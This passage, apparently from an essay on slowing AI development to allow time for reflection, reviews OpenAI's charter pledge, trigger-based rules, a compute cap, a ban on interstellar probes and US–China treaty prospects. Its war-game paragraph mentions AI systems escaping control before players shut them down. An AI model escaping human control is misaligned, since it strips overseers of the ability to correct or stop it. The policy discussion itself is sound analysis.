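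There is little sign that OpenAI would act on its charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI and help it instead. OpenAI decides for itself which rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are, and it left the details to be settled case by case. Its newer safety framework allows it to adjust its requirements when a rival releases something dangerous, which suggests that it expects to keep competing. Even if OpenAI kept the promise, the other developers would still be competing. The promise's stated purpose was to allow time for safety precautions, so any time for reflection would depend on the rival that OpenAI had joined.

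Trigger points can also apply to everyone. Governments could agree now that certain measures will start later, for example when AI does most of the work of AI research. But somebody has to judge when that point has been reached, and companies have already found their own capability tests ambiguous. Scher's worry about the unknown edge also applies here. For reflection, tying the triggers to actions might work better than tying them to capabilities. Putting an AI system in command of nuclear weapons, or creating the first million digital workers, is easier to recognise than a level of intelligence.

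A country could also slow down somewhat without waiting for a treaty. Kokotajlo suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which perhaps take up half today. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%, and that even a government with little expertise could enforce it. At half speed, progress that would have taken two years would take four, but the rule wouldn't require anyone to use the extra two years for reflection.

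### A ban on leaving the Solar System

The temporary ban on interstellar missions suggested by MacAskill and Moorhouse is the clearest case of an agreement made for reflection. It would do almost nothing for AI safety, but it would stop the first country with good rockets from deciding what the galaxy should be used for before others had considered the question. Signatories would give up very little as long as nobody can launch such a mission.

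An agreement would have to be strict, because nobody could catch a fast probe after launch. For now, cheating would be easy to detect. Accelerating one kilogram to 99% of the speed of light takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, or roughly two days of the world's current electricity production, even with no waste. But if energy production doubled every year, after ten years the same launch would take less than three minutes of production. Inspectors would need access to large power sources and launch sites well before then, including those elsewhere in the Solar System. Penalties might still deter a government whose people and property remained on Earth, if somebody was strong enough to impose them.

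The ban also needs a rule for ending it. If "wide consent" means unanimity, one country could keep the ban in place forever, but if it means a majority of the countries with rockets, two or three powers could divide the galaxy between them. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, delegates negotiate a treaty on who gets which galaxies. A reader asked why they didn't first use superintelligent assistants to work out what an ideal civilisation would look like. A co-author replied that this was basically the right thing to do, but that the team had wanted to sketch something more concrete.

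### Would governments sign?

*AI 2040* gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks the scenario makes the politics too easy. An alarmed American president can't simply reorganise data centres and bind the country for a decade, because private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and the Senate has to consent to formal treaties. Friedman also faults the scenario for ignoring how AI could concentrate power further within China's party-state.

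The authors reply in part that their scenario assumes good American decisions rather than forecasting them. They expect the leading AI companies to oppose the deal strongly. Kokotajlo now regrets starting with a grand bargain. He would have America regulate its own companies first and then ask China to adopt matching rules, which would be more convincing than proposing restraint while racing. China would gain access to American algorithms, while America would keep its advantage in chips.

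He also has some evidence from about 100 war games. Players often agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late, after a system had escaped. About ten games began with both countries already interested in a deal like Plan A, and those went much better on average. In roughly two of the failures, the players limited computing power without research transparency, learned little in several years, and then lost everything when a new administration let the companies race. In another game, the players had enough time and succeeded in aligning AI, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping, leaving the rest of humanity no say in what AI was for. Ten games run by the plan's own designers can't show how likely any of these outcomes is.

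In early December 2026, the United States and China had no agreement to slow AI. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The bill, which has not become law, is close to Plan S within one country. Casar has since called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress, which is closer to the first step of Plan A. The public may want more regulation than Congress does. Kokotajlo thinks large parts of the public already want heavy regulation of AI, whatever other countries do.

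Kokotajlo said in July that Chinese leaders probably didn't take loss of control very seriously. He thought more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face might worry them. Leading Chinese scientists have publicly warned about the dangers of advanced AI. The government officially supports safety rules and international cooperation, but this support does not commit China to slowing down.

If the two governments reach a deal, it will probably be because they fear losing control of AI. Negotiators who also want time for reflection would have to write it into that deal, for example by making public consultation a condition for raising the ceiling or by adding the ban on interstellar missions. Both provisions would be easy to include while the main subject was safety, but either government might resist them once it believed its AI was safe.
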